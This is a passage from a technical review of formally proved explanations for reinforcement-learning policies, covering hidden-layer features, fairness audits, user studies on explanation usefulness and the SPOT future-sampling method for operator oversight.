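Explaining more states, or listing every explanation of one state, would also help. At (1,1,1) both robots go, but only the first has the explanation {x1, x2}, which shows that it would go whatever the value of x3. For GridWorld, a table of the policy's action in all 810,000 states would fully specify its behaviour. The table would still not identify the agent's goal, because different goals can lead to the same action in every state the agent can reach.

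Bassan and colleagues suggest extending their work to features in the network's hidden layers. One could cut the network at a hidden layer, treat the values there as inputs, and run the same algorithms on the layers above it. A unit that responds to "cross" would be more informative than a list of pixels, but someone would first have to establish what the unit responds to. Hidden values also can't vary independently, because they all come from the same inputs. If the query allows them to, its proofs remain valid but the explanations may be longer than necessary.

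Explanations based on hidden features would not always distinguish policies that behave differently, either. Each of the two robots has one ReLU, and fixing its output is enough to force the action. At (1,1,1), both robots have the same explanation at that layer, although their input explanations differ.

### Where a proof helps

Despite these limits, an explanation can expose an unexpected dependence, such as the weather in Yvette's case. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* stresses that this works because the explanation is minimal. A set of facts that is merely sufficient may include irrelevant ones, but if any fact is removed from a minimal set, the rest no longer guarantee the same behavior. A useful second test is to vary the surprising fact while holding all the others fixed. Rain by itself changes Yvette's plan, so every explanation of that plan must include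 the weather.

A proof can also rule out a suspected cause. Suppose TurtleBot turns left into a table, and investigators suspect that one laser beam was faulty. They can let that beam's reading take any value, fix everything else, and check whether the robot could have acted differently. UNSAT means that no reading from that beam alone would have prevented the turn, while a SAT result comes with a reading that would have. For a longer run, they would also have to relax the sliding-window rule, since a broken sensor may not obey it.

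Similar questions arise when a decision must not depend on a protected characteristic. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites earlier work by Darwiche and Hirth that used sufficient sets to find such dependence in classifiers. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) applies abductive explanations to cases where a permitted feature may stand in for a protected one. Its algorithm is ordinary deletion, so the result can depend on the order in which it tries removing features.

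A company could exploit this to hide a policy's use of a protected feature. If x3 were that feature, the company could test it first at (1,1,1) and present {x1, x2}, a valid explanation that omits x3. An auditor should therefore ask whether the feature is relevant, or whether it can change the action in any state, rather than accept whichever explanation the company supplies.

Explanations could also contribute to an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. They can support a narrow claim, such as that a different reading from one sensor could not have changed any of 200 recorded emergency turns, but showing that the turns were safe requires different evidence.

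### Whether sufficient sets are what people need

Defenders of formal methods think guarantees are essential when mistakes could do serious harm. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations without rigour foster distrust in high-risk uses. Marques-Silva adds that the way SHAP scores are usually computed can mislead the people who rely on them. The navigation experiments give this some support, since the features that LIME and SHAP selected were rarely sufficient. However, even a correct explanation is useful only if it addresses what the user wants to know.

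Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explanations have no firm basis without a causal model of the system. This objection seems weak for a single action, because the network itself determines what happens when we change an input, and the verifier analyzes that effect. The objection is stronger over several steps, because a transition relation records which states can occur together but not what causes what. This is how a later reading came to "explain" an earlier action. Prefix-sufficiency rules out that case, but an explanation can still include a reading that merely accompanies the one the policy depends on.

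It is also unclear whether people want this kind of answer. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), participants explained the behavior of vehicles in driving scenarios. Even among the explanations that the researchers classed as descriptive, 38% contained words that indicate a purpose. A list of sensor readings gives no purpose, and the two robots show why inferring one would be risky.

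Both 2023 studies judged their explanations largely by size, on the assumption that shorter ones are easier to understand or more meaningful, and neither tested them on users. Experiments with other kinds of explanation suggest that the assumption is only partly right:

- *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) found that removing irrelevant details reduced participants' mental effort, whereas grouping details together improved their understanding. Deleting features from a sufficient set resembles the first of these.
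- In *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024), some participants saw images in which only features irrelevant to an image classifier had changed. They predicted the classifier's outputs better than participants who saw no explanation, with a medium-sized effect. They did not do significantly better on questions about which features mattered.
- *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues that compared contrastive explanations with "why" explanations. Understanding did not differ significantly, but participants with contrastive explanations were better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

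The second result is the most encouraging for sufficient sets, which also show what could change without affecting the output. The third suggests that contrastive sets, which the same solver can compute, may be more useful to an accident investigator. None of these experiments used proved explanations of a reinforcement-learning policy, so how much such explanations help people is still unknown.

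### Looking ahead by sampling

A user deciding whether to follow an agent's advice may care more about where the action leads than about what forced it. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) presents SPOT, a method that shows where actions may lead by building a tree of possible futures. At the current state, SPOT draws 100 actions from the policy's probabilities, counts how often each one occurs, and simulates the state that follows each distinct action. It repeats this at every new state until the tree is three steps deep.

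The test case was a traffic light with four possible phases and a policy with 21 inputs. One tree needs at most 2,100 draws and 84 simulated steps. The method uses no solver, so a larger network adds only the time needed to run it. SPOT then compares the most likely path with the main alternative and recommends that a human operator trust the agent, keep watching or intervene.

In the demonstration, a stationary vehicle blocked a lane beyond the range of the sensors, so the readings looked normal. Two decisions later, SPOT advised the operator to intervene, because another phase led to better results in the simulation. SHAP scores showed only which readings had influenced the current choice. An abductive explanation would also have missed the blockage, since the blocked queue was not among the policy's inputs. But it could have proved that the policy would choose the same phase whenever the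 fixed readings recurred, no matter how long the hidden queue became.

SPOT's advantage in this example depends on the stationary vehicle being in the simulator. At a real junction, someone would have to add the blockage to the simulator, and by then the operator would know about it too. Gozlan and Goldman illustrate the method with two decisions from this scenario and don't report how often its advice was right. They plan to test it with users.

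SPOT's formal guarantees are also much weaker. Gozlan and Goldman prove that, as the number of draws grows without limit, the most frequent action in the sample will almost certainly be the policy's most probable one. For a single state, one can read that action directly from the network's output. With 100 draws, SPOT has about a 37% chance of missing an action with a probability of 1%, and the tree would then omit that action's consequences. Even a complete tree covers only futures that begin in the current state, whereas a sufficient set covers every state that shares the fixed readings.

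SPOT could pick out the decisions that seem to lead to bad outcomes, and a verifier could then explain only those. With 21 inputs, each explanation would take 21 deletion queries and give the operator a set of readings that were enough to make the policy choose that phase.
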